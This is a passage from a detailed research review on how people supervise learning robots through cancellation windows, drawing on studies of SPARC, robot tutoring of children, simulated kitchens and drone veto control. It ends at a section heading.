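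Novices stepped in earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while people with more experience gave it time to recover. One intermediate participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Waiting seems to have been reasonable. When the researchers continued the simulations, robots helped by the two more experienced groups covered significantly more area than robots left alone, but robots helped by novices did not. Yet the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, slightly above the experienced group's 6.8.

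The time before an intervention can include a deliberate decision to wait and see, so 20 seconds should not be taken as the response time a cancellation window has to allow for. Participants were allowed only one intervention per mission, which may also have encouraged them to wait. With a proposal, the supervisor has to decide before the robot moves, and an experienced supervisor who is used to letting a robot correct itself might let a doubtful proposal through. The evidence on expertise is modest, because there were only five experienced participants and the analysis treated each person's four missions as independent observations.

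In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was making a mistake. Each person watched 64 placements. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of them for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. The arm moved directly to its goal, along an exaggerated path that revealed the goal early (called legible motion), or along a misleading path.

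With direct motion, people made their first correction 13.5 seconds after the better robot started moving and 14.3 seconds after the worse one did. With legible motion, they took 13.6 and 14.8 seconds. These times are long mainly because timing began when the robot started moving, well before an error was visible. People corrected the worse robot when it had only 4% or 5% of its path left, compared with 14% to 16% for the better one. If the robot had announced which hole it was aiming for, people could have judged the action before it moved.

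People missed 2.8% of the necessary corrections with the better robot and 11.3% with the worse one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. People also made more unnecessary corrections to the better robot, 9.8% against 2.0%. The researchers suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

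However, the miss rates are hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. Each person with the worse robot saw 48 failures and 16 successes. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, about five of the roughly 21 placements they left alone were failures. That is about a quarter, but the paper reports 4%. The finding that people corrected the better robot earlier is the safer of the two results because it does not depend on these rates, although the analysis again treated repeated trials by one person as independent.

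### What a better design can shorten

Response time is the time taken to notice, judge and stop, and different changes help with each. Noticing is the easiest to improve. A message on a tablet is purely visual, and the supervisor has good reason to be looking elsewhere. A sound or vibration reaches her anyway, and adding one saved more time in the driving studies than any other change in the table. In a classroom, vibration would alert her without distracting the child.

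Judging an action depends partly on the display. "Congratulate: fed the mouse" would be more useful to the supervisor than "congratulate", because she could compare the robot's reason with what she saw. But if she didn't know whether the child had fed the right animal, she would still have to find out. More expressive robot movements look less promising on present evidence, since legible motion did not significantly improve people's accuracy with the robot arm. However, that experiment had ten people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

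Announcing the action earlier doesn't make it easier to judge, but it lets the supervisor start sooner. If the robot can predict two seconds ahead that the child will finish a move, it can show its proposal then, which gives the supervisor two more seconds without delaying the praise. But the child may do something else in the meantime, and the supervisor will then have judged a situation that no longer exists.

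Designers can shorten the action itself by putting the button where the supervisor's hand already is and making it large enough to press without looking. The one-second gain at a second takeover suggests that practice shortens the whole response. Times from a rehearsed supervisor therefore underestimate how long a first-time user needs.

Researchers have also tried replacing the button with brain signals. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017) used scalp electrodes to record volunteers' brain activity while a Baxter robot chose between two objects. When people see an error, their brains produce a characteristic signal, called an error-related potential, without deliberate effort. The system checked the recordings for this signal and used it to correct the robot's choice during the task. If the system missed the first signal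 or raised a false alarm, the robot's response could provoke a second error signal, and using it greatly improved the classification.

Using electrodes to detect the supervisor's error signal removes the button press, but the supervisor must still watch the robot and recognise the mistake, because someone looking at something else produces no error signal. For someone whose finger is already on a button, the press takes only about a tenth of a second, so the possible saving is small. It would be larger for someone with busy hands. The designer has to weigh the time saved against the inconvenience of wearing electrodes and the errors of the classifier, which can cancel right actions as well as miss wrong ones.

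### When the supervisor stops watching

Senft's thesis raises the concern that a supervisor may come to trust a robot that is usually right and stop checking its proposals. This risk is especially high in SPARC because, with passive approval, the supervisor has less to do as the robot improves. If the robot makes a proposal every ten seconds and 98% of them are right, the supervisor needs to stop one only about every eight minutes.

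The driving studies give some indirect support for this concern. Mean takeover time was 2.14 seconds in cars that required drivers to monitor the road and 2.80 seconds in cars that did not. The second group also tended to have more time available and other tasks to do, so trust may not be the cause. The experiment with the robot arm seems to point the other way, but its better robot still failed in a quarter of its placements. That is far more frequent than one error in 50, and it was often enough to keep people alert.

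A supervisor's inattention can undo much of what the robot gains by learning. Suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong, and that the supervisor watches 95% of the time and stops 90% of the errors she is watching for. Errors then get through on 1.45% of all proposals. Later, only one proposal in 50 is wrong, but she watches just half the time. If she still stops 90% of errors while watching, they get through on 1.1% of proposals. The robot proposes a fifth as many wrong actions as before, but the number it carries out has fallen by only about a quarter.

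A longer window would hardly help. Even if it let the supervisor stop every error she was watching for, the rate would fall only from 1.1% to 1.0%.

The designer can test a supervisor's attention by occasionally showing her a plainly wrong proposal that the robot will discard whether or not she cancels it. The software should exclude these test proposals from the robot's training. If she misses many of them, adding an alert sound or requiring her explicit approval is likely to help more than lengthening the cancellation window.

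## Laboratory experiments with a fixed window

In a few experiments, people have supervised a learning robot through a cancellation window. The laboratory studies of SPARC compared a robot that learned with one that did not, and compared SPARC with another teaching method, but they did not compare windows of different lengths. They are good evidence that people can teach a robot this way. Evidence about the length of the window has to come mostly from how the participants behaved.

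### A robot in place of a child

In the first SPARC experiment, published in 2015, ten people controlled a robot that helped a second robot, which simulated a child. The intended use was therapy for children with autism. In such therapy, a person often chooses everything the robot does, an arrangement called "Wizard of Oz" that leaves the person little attention for the child.

The experiment compared a robot that learned from its supervisor's choices with one that did not. Supervisors achieved about the same performance with both, but they intervened less often with the learning robot and felt that supervising it was less work.

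People may have intervened less because the robot's proposals had improved, or because they had stopped bothering to correct it. The similar performance favours the first explanation, because a robot making more uncorrected mistakes should have been less helpful to the simulated child. With only ten people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance. Its results concern the benefit of better proposals and don't show how long people need to judge them.

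### Two seconds in a simulated kitchen

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 40 people teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Most of them knew little about robots or machine learning. Sophie's kitchen had a shelf, a table and an oven, with a bowl, a spoon, a tray, flour and eggs as the objects. Sophie could move left or right and pick up, drop or use an object. The shortest successful run took 28 actions, and some mistakes, such as putting the spoon in the oven, ended the attempt immediately.

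In the SPARC version, the robot looked at the object or place involved in its next action and waited two seconds. If the teacher did nothing, it carried out the action. If she right-clicked on something else, it acted on her choice instead.

This version had no plain cancel button, so the teacher could stop a wrong proposal only by choosing a replacement. That is harder than a veto because she has to know which action is right, not just that the proposed one is wrong. She also had to infer from the robot's gaze what it was about to do. People take just over half a second to sort coloured letters, which leaves about a second and a half of the window for thinking about the recipe and the interface.

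The alternative was interactive reinforcement learning, a method by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, who also designed the original kitchen game. The robot acted first, and the teacher then used a slider to reward or punish the action. She could also click on an object to draw the robot's attention to it, but could not order a particular action or send the robot to another part of the kitchen. After a negative score, the robot tried to undo its last action.

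Everyone had three sessions with each method, and half the participants started with SPARC. In each session they taught a fresh robot for as long as they liked, up to 25 minutes, and then the robot attempted the task alone. Its score was the number of steps it completed out of six, from putting the bowl on the table to putting the filled tray in the oven. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *SPARC*, a 2016 workshop paper, had already reported the results for the first session:

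| First session | SPARC | Interactive reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the test (median) | 6 | 0 |
| Failures during teaching (median) | 3 | 9 |
| Teaching time (median) | 9.0 min | 16.3 min |
| Inputs from the teacher (median) | 141 | 248 |

Participants rated their workload after all three sessions with each method. The score combines ratings of mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. It averaged 8.95 for those who started with SPARC and 12.9 for those who started with the alternative. After the groups switched methods, it averaged 7.44 for those who moved to SPARC and 13.9 for those who moved away from it. At the end, 38 of the 40 participants preferred SPARC.

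The difference in performance is far too large to be chance. Part of the difference in workload, though, may reflect success, because the questionnaire asks about frustration and performance and most people failed with the other method.

First-time SPARC teachers needed fewer inputs in total mainly because they finished sooner. Dividing the median teaching time by the median number of inputs gives roughly one input every 3.8 seconds with SPARC and every 3.9 seconds with the alternative, so teachers were about as busy with either method while they were teaching. The first session's totals show little of the reduction in work that passive approval is supposed to bring as the robot improves.

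Before starting the test, 37.5% of participants let the SPARC robot complete the whole task without a single command, to make sure it was ready. They would have waited at least 56 seconds for windows to close during that run, because the task took 28 actions with a two-second window each. A five-second window would have raised this to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

The teachers improved with practice. In the group that began with SPARC, median teaching time fell from 9.0 minutes in the first session to 3.6 in the second and 2.5 in the third. The robot started each session untrained, so the improvement came from the teachers. By each group's last SPARC session, the median number of failures was zero.

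Senft and colleagues attribute the failures and long teaching times in the first session to an unclear interface. Participants had to discover what the robot's gaze meant, which actions were possible and what a click would do. A two-second window may therefore be too short in a participant's first session but comfortable by the third. The paper reports failures per session but not response times, so readers cannot tell how many first-session failures a longer window would have prevented.

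SPARC did not always work, even with practice. The paper mentions 79 successful trials with it. If these were among the 120 SPARC sessions, about a third ended with a robot that could not bake the cake.

### The expert's runs

One of the researchers also taught the robot five times with each method, following the best possible strategy. With SPARC, teaching took 0.60 minutes on average and the robot never failed. With interactive reinforcement learning, it took 4.5 minutes and the robot failed 3.2 times per run.

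The failures are the study's clearest evidence for letting the teacher act before the robot does. The expert knew exactly what the robot should do, but with the alternative method could often judge an action only after the robot had carried it out, so better teaching could not have prevented those errors.

The expert's speed is less informative about the window. The robot took at least 28 actions in 36 seconds, averaging at most 1.3 seconds per action, which is shorter than the two-second wait. The expert must therefore have chosen many of the actions directly, and each command must have ended the wait early. This is expected with a robot that has learned nothing yet, since its proposals are mostly wrong. But it means that the fastest and safest teaching in the study came largely from steering the robot rather than from letting its correct proposals pass.

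### How much of the result comes from the window

The two methods used the same learning algorithm, but the cancellation window was not the only difference between them. With SPARC, the teacher saw the robot's intended action in advance, could order any action at any time and never had to give a score, because the robot automatically rewarded itself for whatever it carried out. Any of these differences could have helped even without a cancellation window. A version in which the robot showed its intended action and waited for explicit approval might have done as well or better.

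Participants preferred the robot they could direct, and their explanations suggest that being able to give orders mattered most. Half of them used words such as "control" or "command" to explain their preference, although the question had not mentioned control. Ten of the 40 found the other method more natural, some because the robot seemed to be thinking for itself or learning from its mistakes.

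The alternative also did unusually badly. Only 12.5% of participants managed to teach the whole task with it, compared with 12 out of 13 in Thomaz and Breazeal's original study. Senft and colleagues point out that the earlier participants knew more about machine learning. Senft's team also had to rebuild the kitchen from its published description. The original paper gave too little detail to reproduce its more exploratory rule for choosing actions, so they made the robot always choose the action it rated highest. A better version of the alternative might have narrowed the gap, though it would still have let the robot make mistakes before the teacher could respond.

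A more important limitation for choosing a window is that the kitchen was a simulation that changed only when the robot acted. If the robot waited two seconds before picking up the eggs, nothing else changed in the meantime. Every proposal had an unlimited validity window, so waiting only made the session longer. The study therefore tested the protective benefit of a cancellation window in a setting where delay did almost no harm.

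Even the window's protective effect is hard to measure from the results. A failure with SPARC could occur because the teacher missed a cancellation, judged a bad proposal to be right, or ordered the wrong action herself. A designer would need to separate these causes to estimate the share of wrong proposals that people stop within two seconds.

### A pause that grew with uncertainty

The research that produced Sophie's kitchen comes closest to an experiment on waiting time in robot learning. In the first version of the game, players could only score what the robot had done. Many used the scores to indicate objects they wanted it to use next, despite instructions that this would not work.

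Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, added a 1.5-second pause before each action. During the pause, the player could click on an object, and the robot would choose at random among the actions involving that object. This differs from a cancellation window because the robot had not yet announced an action for the player to reject, but it also let the player influence the robot before it moved.

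Players who could guide the robot needed 49% fewer attempts and 55% fewer actions to teach it than players who could only score it. Their robots also failed 37.5% less often. The gain was smaller but still clear for an expert, who needed 93 actions with guidance and 152 without it.

These figures suggest that a pause before every action can make learning faster overall. Ordinary players needed 816 actions without guidance and about 370 with it. If every pause ran its full length, 370 of them would add a little over nine minutes. But guidance saved almost 450 actions, so it would still save time overall if an action otherwise took more than about 1.2 seconds. The cost model for a cancellation window leaves out this benefit because it considers one proposal at a time. It counts a pause before a right action as pure loss, even if what the teacher does in other pauses shortens learning overall.

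In a second experiment, Thomaz made the length of the pause depend on the robot's uncertainty. Before acting, the robot looked for one second at the object involved in each of its highest-rated actions, counting all those with about the same rating. The pause therefore lasted one second when one action was clearly rated highest, and four seconds when four actions with different objects were rated about equally. The other group played with a robot that always paused for the same time and did not use its gaze in this way.

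More than 75 people played the game online, and the main comparison included 53 of them. Thomaz measured how much of each player's guidance came when the robot had few or many options:

| Share of the player's guidance given when the robot had | Same pause every time | Gaze, one second per option |
|---|---|---|
| Three options or fewer | 85% | 79% |
| Three options or more | 36% | 48% |

Cases with exactly three options count in both rows, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Subtracting the overlap shows that the share of guidance given when the robot was undecided, with four or five options, rose from 15% to 21%, while the share given when it had only one or two fell from 64% to 52%.

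Thomaz concludes that showing uncertainty helps people time their guidance, which is plausible, but the gaze also changed how long they had to give it. A robot choosing between five objects gave the player up to five seconds to click, while a robot with one favourite gave only one second. Players would give more guidance during the longer pauses even if none of them understood what the gaze meant. The measure also does not account for how often each robot was uncertain. If the robots that used gaze were undecided more often, more of the guidance would have come at those moments anyway.

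Separating the two explanations would require one group that saw the gaze within a pause of constant length and another that had the longer pauses without the gaze. The statistical evidence is also modest. Both differences were significant in one-sided tests (*p* = 0.015 for the first row and 0.027 for the second), but the second would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

In Thomaz's experiment, the robot looked at several objects to show the player that it needed help. In Senft and colleagues' later SPARC kitchen study, the robot always looked at one object to show what it would do next and waited two seconds, however uncertain it was. The teacher could therefore see what the robot proposed, but not which proposals most needed checking.

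### Drones that fire unless vetoed

Research on drone supervision has compared drones that act unless the supervisor vetoes the action, usually called management by exception, with drones that act only if the supervisor consents, usually called management by consent. The drones do not learn from their supervisor, but the supervisor faces much the same problem of noticing a proposed action and deciding whether to stop it.

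In an early comparison published in 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four simulated drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs). *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, summarises this work and a related study. Management by consent had clear advantages over manual control, but the results for the veto were mixed. In the first study, people performed best and were most aware of the situation when the computer needed their consent. In the second, consent and veto produced the same results.

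So the veto never did better than consent, although it requires less work from the operator. This may be because having to approve an action makes people look at it. Cummings and Mitchell object that both studies applied a single level of automation to everything, from flying the aircraft to choosing when to use its weapons. The results cannot show which of these tasks suffered under a veto.

Their own experiment kept the lower levels constant. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, while the operators changed routes and schedules when something unexpected happened and answered questions from their commanders. Four versions of the display gave the operators increasing amounts of help.

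In three of the versions, the operator had to arm and fire the weapons herself. The first showed the schedule as a table, the second showed it as a coloured timeline, and the third added warnings and advice about busy periods. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons automatically once the conditions were met. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared next to the drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, and the operator could use it to veto the action.

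Operators with the veto showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer does without checking it properly. If they let through actions they should have stopped, slow reactions are an unlikely explanation, because the 30-second window is about 11 times the average takeover time in the driving studies. It is more likely that they were not examining the actions, and a longer window would not have changed that.

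Twelve people did two half-hour sessions each, for a total of 24 sessions. That averages six per display, which is too few for a precise estimate of how often people missed a veto. None of the four displays required consent for an action the computer had prepared. The fairest comparison is between the timeline alone and the timeline with automatic firing, which shows what happens when a veto replaces doing the job by hand.

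The experiment shows how a long window can run without delaying the action. Each drone had to fire within a set period, a strict validity window, because friendly forces might be in the area at other times. The computer had the schedule in advance, so it could display the veto box before the drone was due to fire. The 30 seconds ran while the drone was still on its way, so a correct action could start on time.

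A tutoring robot usually cannot propose an action half a minute before it is due, because it cannot predict that early whether a child will feed the right animal. It could do so for planned actions, such as introducing the next round of the game. In the cost model, a window that opens this early adds no cost until it runs past the time the action is due, so there is no reason to make it short.

A related paper on the same kind of drone supervision, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used a simulation to estimate how many drones one person can handle. It added up the time drones spend waiting while their operator turns to a new problem and deals with it, is busy with other drones, or has not yet noticed that they need her. Including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mostly because of the time before she noticed.

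Management by exception should remove much of the waiting, because the drones need the operator less. Even so, the time she took to notice problems reduced the predicted number of drones she could handle by 36%, compared with a calculation without any waiting. Ten drones would become about six, for example. The result is a model's prediction, and it concerns drones that wait for help, whereas a robot with a cancellation window acts when nobody responds.

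### The missing experiment

No published experiment on robot learning appears to have varied the length of the cancellation window while keeping everything else the same. The drone studies described here did not vary the veto time either. Comparing the two-second window in the kitchen with the 30-second window for the drones would not isolate the effect of window length. The tasks, controls and consequences also differed, and any of these could explain a difference in errors.

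Such an experiment would not have to be large. In the worked example, lengthening the window from 1.64 to 2 seconds lets the supervisor stop 90% of wrong actions instead of 78%. Researchers would need about 140 wrong proposals at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one proposal in ten is wrong, that means 1,400 proposals at each length, or 50 cakes in Sophie's kitchen. The windows would total less than an hour at each length across all participants. Because responses from the same person tend to be alike, researchers would need somewhat more proposals than this, but a study the size of the one in 2017 could still collect them.

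Unlike the kitchen task, this one would need to include some right actions that stop being right while the robot waits, because otherwise the longest window would always look the safest. The researchers would also have to record when each proposal appeared, whether it was right, and when the supervisor responded, even if the window had already closed. They could use the late responses to estimate how many more errors the supervisor would have caught with a slightly longer window.

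## Field studies with children, patients and trainers

The 2019 tutoring study by Senft and colleagues was the first to use SPARC with a robot that interacted with people. Unlike in the simulated kitchen, where nothing changed while the robot waited, the child kept playing, so a proposed action could become outdated during the cancellation window. The robot learned well, but the teacher's workload did not fall as the researchers had predicted. Part of the reason appears in a second-by-second log of one session and in the teacher's diary.

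### The classroom study

Seventy-five children with an average age of 9.4 took part, from two primary schools in Plymouth. In the food-web game, they moved ten animals around a touchscreen so that each could eat before its energy ran out. A round ended when three animals had run out of energy. Every child played four rounds. Before the first round, after the second and after the fourth, they took a test on what each animal eats.

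The researchers compared three groups of 25 children. In the passive group, the robot gave instructions at the start and no help during the game. In the supervised group, it learned from its teacher through SPARC and kept what it had learned from one child to the next. In the autonomous group, it used the finished policy without a teacher.

The same doctoral student in psychology taught the robot in all 25 supervised sessions. She knew little about machine learning and did not know what the study was testing, although she later became one of the paper's authors. She practised on two children, and the researchers then cleared the robot's memory.

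During the game she sat out of the child's view with a tablet that mirrored the touchscreen. The robot had 655 possible actions, too many to give each its own button. To make the robot move an animal, she moved that animal on the tablet, and she used buttons for praise, encouragement and reminders of the rules. She also marked the items on the screen that had led to her choice.

Twice a second, the learning algorithm compared the current state of the game with its stored examples. It described the state with 210 numbers, such as each animal's energy and the time since the child had last touched it. Each example contained an action, the features relevant to it, and a score that was positive if the teacher had selected or accepted the action and negative if she had refused it. When the current state was similar enough to a good example, the robot proposed that example's action on the tablet.

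The paper describes the cancellation window as "a short delay". Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues wrote a workshop paper, *Robots in the classroom*, while the study was running. In it, they put the delay at "a few seconds" and noted that this kept the robot below one action a second. They expected some actions to become less suitable during the wait, so they suggested that future robots could let the teacher override only higher-level actions, whose exact timing matters less.

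### What the children gained

The researchers counted the different correct feedings each child discovered in a round and timed the round. They compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference between two groups than no difference. They took a value above 3 as evidence of a difference and a value below one third as evidence of no difference.

| Bayes factor for a difference | Supervised and passive | Autonomous and passive | Supervised and autonomous |
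|---|---|---|---|
| Different correct feedings | 512 | 246 | 0.15 |
| Length of the round | 118 | 2.90 | 0.29 |

Children with either active robot found more correct feedings than children with the passive one. The result for round length is weaker because the comparison across all three groups was inconclusive. Senft's doctoral thesis, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (2018), reports an improvement of 10% to 30% in the game measures.

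However, the children did not learn more. On average, those with the passive robot gained 12% of the knowledge they had lacked at the start, those with the supervised robot 11%, and those with the autonomous robot 14%. The Bayes factor for any difference was 0.15. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the learned behaviour only with no help, so a random or hand-written policy might have done as well.

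The comparison between the supervised and autonomous robots is the most useful one for studying the cancellation window. To make the robot autonomous, the researchers replaced the teacher's tablet with a program that accepted every proposal after a short delay, so it never cancelled an action. By these measures, children with the autonomous robot did about as well as those whose robot had a teacher.

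This suggests that by the end of training a missed cancellation did little measurable harm. In the cost model, *L* was small, which makes a window hard to justify. But the autonomous robot had learned from all 25 training sessions, while the supervised group included the first children, whose robot had learned almost nothing. A missed cancellation may have done much more harm in those early sessions. The measures would also not detect some harms, such as confusion when a child is praised for a mistake.

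The autonomous robot also reproduced the teacher's timing. For each type of action they analysed, the researchers measured the time between the child last feeding an animal and the robot acting, and found no difference between the two robots. The autonomous robot also waited before acting, so its timing might have differed without the delay. Before removing the window from a trained robot, a designer should first check whether its actions would then come too early.

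### The workload that did not fall

Senft and colleagues predicted that the teacher would accept more proposals as the robot learned, refuse fewer, and choose fewer actions herself. All three numbers stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions. Straight-line trends explained 2% of the variation between sessions in accepted proposals, 9% in refused proposals and 0.1% in actions she chose herself, and none was statistically significant.

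With only 25 sessions, the test could easily have missed a moderate trend. It had an 80% chance of detecting a trend only if the trend explained more than a quarter of the variation. The data do rule out the large fall that passive approval is supposed to produce, in which the teacher ends up making only occasional corrections.

The degrees of freedom in the timing analysis imply that the supervised robot carried out about 1,200 actions of the five main types, or 49 per child, and the autonomous robot about 1,400, or 56 per child. The researchers attribute the differences in how often the robots used each action to the learning algorithm, which relied on some stored examples much more than others. The teacher's refusals probably also contributed, because nobody refused the autonomous robot's proposals.

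The paper gives the teaching time as a little over three hours, although an earlier workshop paper gave about an hour and a half. If the three-hour figure is right, the supervised robot acted about once every nine seconds. This is much slower than the limit of one action every two seconds in Senft's thesis, so the length of the window probably did not limit the robot's pace.

The count of accepted proposals doesn't show how often the teacher approved passively. The researchers recorded whether each proposal was executed or refused, but not whether the teacher had confirmed the executed ones or left them alone. Only leaving a proposal alone saves her work. If she confirmed most of the proposals she liked, she was using the window much like explicit approval, and the robot's improvement could not have reduced her inputs much.

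### One minute of play

The published log covers the first minute of play with the 23rd child, when the robot's training was nearly complete. The robot made eight proposals:

| Time of proposal | Proposal | Teacher's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 s | Congratulate | Refused | 1.0 s |
| 14.6 s | Encourage | Confirmed | 2.3 s |
| 20.6 s | Congratulate | Moved the dragonfly towards the fly instead | 2.8 s |
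| 30.7 s | Encourage | Refused | 1.1 s |
| 34.7 s | Remind of the rules | Refused | 1.3 s |
| 38.3 s | Congratulate | Moved the mouse towards the wheat instead | 6.1 s |
| 51.4 s | Congratulate | Confirmed | 0.9 s |
| 54.4 s | Congratulate | Refused | 1.7 s |

The teacher refused four of the eight proposals and replaced two with another action. The refusals took 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, with a median of 1.2, which is also the median in the worked example. The replacements took longer, probably because she had to think of a better action, move an animal on the tablet and mark the relevant features. In the kitchen study, teachers could stop the robot only by choosing a replacement, so their two-second window may have been tighter than it looks.

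If the classroom window was also two seconds and nothing could extend it, she would have stopped four of the six unwanted proposals. The cost model predicts 90% for a window of that length. But four out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%, and the log covers only one minute with one teacher. The log shows how a window works in practice, but designers should not use it to choose a length.

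The recorded refusals are also likely to be faster than her typical response. She cannot refuse an action after its window has closed, so late attempts are not logged as refusals. A designer who measured response times from these refusals alone would conclude that the existing window was long enough, however short it was.

The delay of 6.1 seconds seems too long for a window of "a few seconds". The timer may have stopped when the teacher started composing her own action, or the proposal may already have gone. A version of the log in the paper's supplement has an extra entry, "reset", at 41.8 seconds, 3.5 seconds after the proposal. If the reset cleared the proposal from the tablet, her action at 44.4 seconds was a new command rather than a late response.

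The confirmation after 2.3 seconds is also ambiguous. No entry in that minute records an automatic execution, so this "confirmation" may be a two-second window running out, followed by a short software delay. A log used to choose a window length needs separate entries for confirmations, automatic executions and lapsed proposals.

Stopping the timer when the teacher first touches the tablet would be a sensible design. The window would then have to cover only the time she needs to notice a proposal and decide to intervene, and she could take longer to choose a replacement. If she touched the tablet and then did nothing, the robot would have to drop the proposal, which might be out of date by then.

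### Praise that arrives too late

The log also shows how quickly praise can become outdated. At 36.0 seconds, the child fed the mouse to the wolf. The robot proposed congratulating the child at 38.3 seconds, but the child had already picked up the grasshopper. At 42.1 seconds, the child tried to feed the grasshopper an apple, which was a mistake.

If the teacher had not responded, a robot with a two-second window would have begun its praise at 40.3 seconds, while the child was still moving the grasshopper. With a four-second window, it would have begun at 42.3 seconds, just after the mistake. The longer window would have given the teacher more time to stop the praise, but the praise would have done more harm if she didn't stop it. In the cost model, delay makes right actions less valuable, but here the extra delay would have made the praise misleading as well as late.

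The first proposal shows that a supervisor can refuse an action because of its timing. The child fed a fly to the frog at 4.9 seconds, and the robot proposed congratulations at 6.6. The teacher refused one second later, just as the child touched the fly to begin another move. That move succeeded at 8.0 seconds, and at 9.1 the teacher selected congratulations herself. The refusal button appears in the log as "wait", and she evidently had no objection to praising the child.

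With a plain cancel button, a teacher cannot show whether an action is wrong or only too early. A button that postponed an action like praise until the end of the child's current move could save the teacher from cancelling it and then ordering it again. It would also avoid training the learning algorithm against praise that was only early.

### Cancelling before judging

Senft and colleagues divide the teacher's diary into three phases with approximate boundaries. In the first three sessions she concentrated on making the robot behave well and paid little attention to its proposals. In the third session she wrote, "I'm skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". She also noted that she was dismissing more suggestions than she wanted to.

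In sessions 4 to 11, the supervisor looked at the proposals more but did not give them much credit. She called the robot "a bit overwhelming" in session 4. In session 6 she let few of its suggestions through because she wanted to slow the game down. She began to trust the robot in session 12, though never completely. In session 13 she noticed that it often suggested good things "but I was auto-skipping them".

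The cost model assumes that a supervisor judges each proposal before deciding whether to cancel it, but this teacher sometimes cancelled before judging. That is reasonable under passive approval when she has no time to think, because cancelling is the only way to be sure that the robot doesn't do something wrong.

Whether the teacher should cancel proposals she has no time to judge depends on how often the robot is wrong. If a wrong action does three times as much harm as a right action does good, she should cancel whenever the chance of a wrong action exceeds one in four. The robot's error rate may well have been higher than that in the first sessions, when it knew very little. As it improved, the same habit would have blocked mostly good actions, and the teacher evidently kept cancelling after the error rate no longer justified it.

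The habit also keeps the teacher from seeing the robot's progress. A teacher who cancels every proposed action never sees how the child responds to the robot's own choices, and has less reason to start trusting those choices. Each hasty cancellation also gives the algorithm a negative score for what may have been a good action.

According to the diary, the teacher refused proposals because they were wrong, because she had no time to check them and because she wanted a slower game. The number of refusals could therefore have stayed constant even if the proposals improved a good deal. After supervising the robot for several sessions, she reported that controlling it had become very easy, but that she still tended not to let it carry out its suggestions "even when they are valid".

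She reported that her workload fell, even though the number of her inputs did not. By the later sessions she could type notes on a laptop at the start of an interaction while keeping an eye on the tablet. The researchers take this as a sign that supervising had become easier, and it probably had. But a supervisor who is typing has to move her hands to the tablet before she can stop an action, and drivers holding a phone or similar device needed an extra 1.3 seconds to take over from an automated car. Even if she found the task easy, a wrong proposal made while she was typing could have reached the child before she stopped it.

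### Too many proposals

Senft and colleagues attribute the constant workload mainly to the robot proposing actions too often. This sometimes left the teacher too little time to evaluate each one properly.

In the logged minute, a proposal arrived every 6.8 seconds on average. The two longest gaps, 10.1 and 13.1 seconds, each included a movement that the teacher had ordered and that took the robot three or four seconds. The other gaps averaged 4.9 seconds. Three times, she had less than three seconds between dealing with one proposal and seeing the next. In that time she had to look back at the game, work out what the child was doing and decide whether the robot should help.

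A longer window would not have given her more of this time, because she had already responded. The algorithm checked the game twice a second, so another proposal could follow a cancellation almost at once. A longer window reduces the rate of proposals only when the supervisor leaves them alone, because the robot then has to wait for the window to end before it can act and propose something else.

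The length of the window determines how long the teacher can spend on one proposal before the robot acts, while the rate of proposals determines how many judgements she has to make and how much time she has left to watch the child. If proposals come too fast, she will use less of each window because she knows another is coming. A longer window would help if she were slow to judge, but here the problem is the rate of proposals.

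A minimum gap between proposals would lower their rate. If the robot had dropped any proposal made less than ten seconds after the last one it had shown, the teacher would have seen four proposals in that minute instead of eight. She would have avoided three of the six she turned down but lost one of the two she confirmed. A fixed gap therefore reduces the pressure on the teacher without improving the share of good proposals, which would have stayed at one in four.

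Some of the excess was repetition. Five of the eight proposals were congratulations, and the last came 2.1 seconds after the teacher had confirmed the one before. The child had fed the mouse again by then, so the praise was accurate, but it was probably too much. The algorithm's description of the game included the time since the robot's last action, so it could in principle have learned to hold back. However, it compared situations using only the features marked as relevant to each stored example. If the teacher had not marked the time since the last action, it would not have counted. A rule against repeating the same kind of action within a few seconds would not depend on her remembering to teach it.

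The researchers recommend giving teachers more control over the teaching process, including the learning algorithm's settings. This teacher might have benefited most from a setting that made the robot propose fewer actions.

### When a wrong action gets through

The teacher reported making a few errors during the study. According to Senft and colleagues' workshop paper *From Evaluating to Teaching*, she could press a button to remove examples from the robot's memory and keep it from learning a mistake, but she had no way to repair the effect on the child. The team had assumed that the teacher would never make a mistake, so they had not planned for wrong actions by the robot. They intended to give later versions ways to recover, such as apologizing.

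A tutoring robot that can say "sorry, that wasn't right" may have less need for a cancellation window than one that can't, because the apology reduces the harm of a missed cancellation. In the base case of the cost model, the best window is only slightly better than none, so an apology that removed a tenth of the harm would make immediate execution the better choice. The apology needs to be quick, because if it comes several seconds later, the child may not know which remark the robot is taking back.

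Repair also lets the supervisor respond to a mistaken action after the window has closed. In the classroom, the tablet could have shown a "take back" button for a few seconds after each action. Pressing it would have prompted the robot to correct itself and removed the example from its memory. The presses would also have recorded the missed cancellations that the teacher noticed, including those not in a log of refusals.

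### Therapists and fitness instructors

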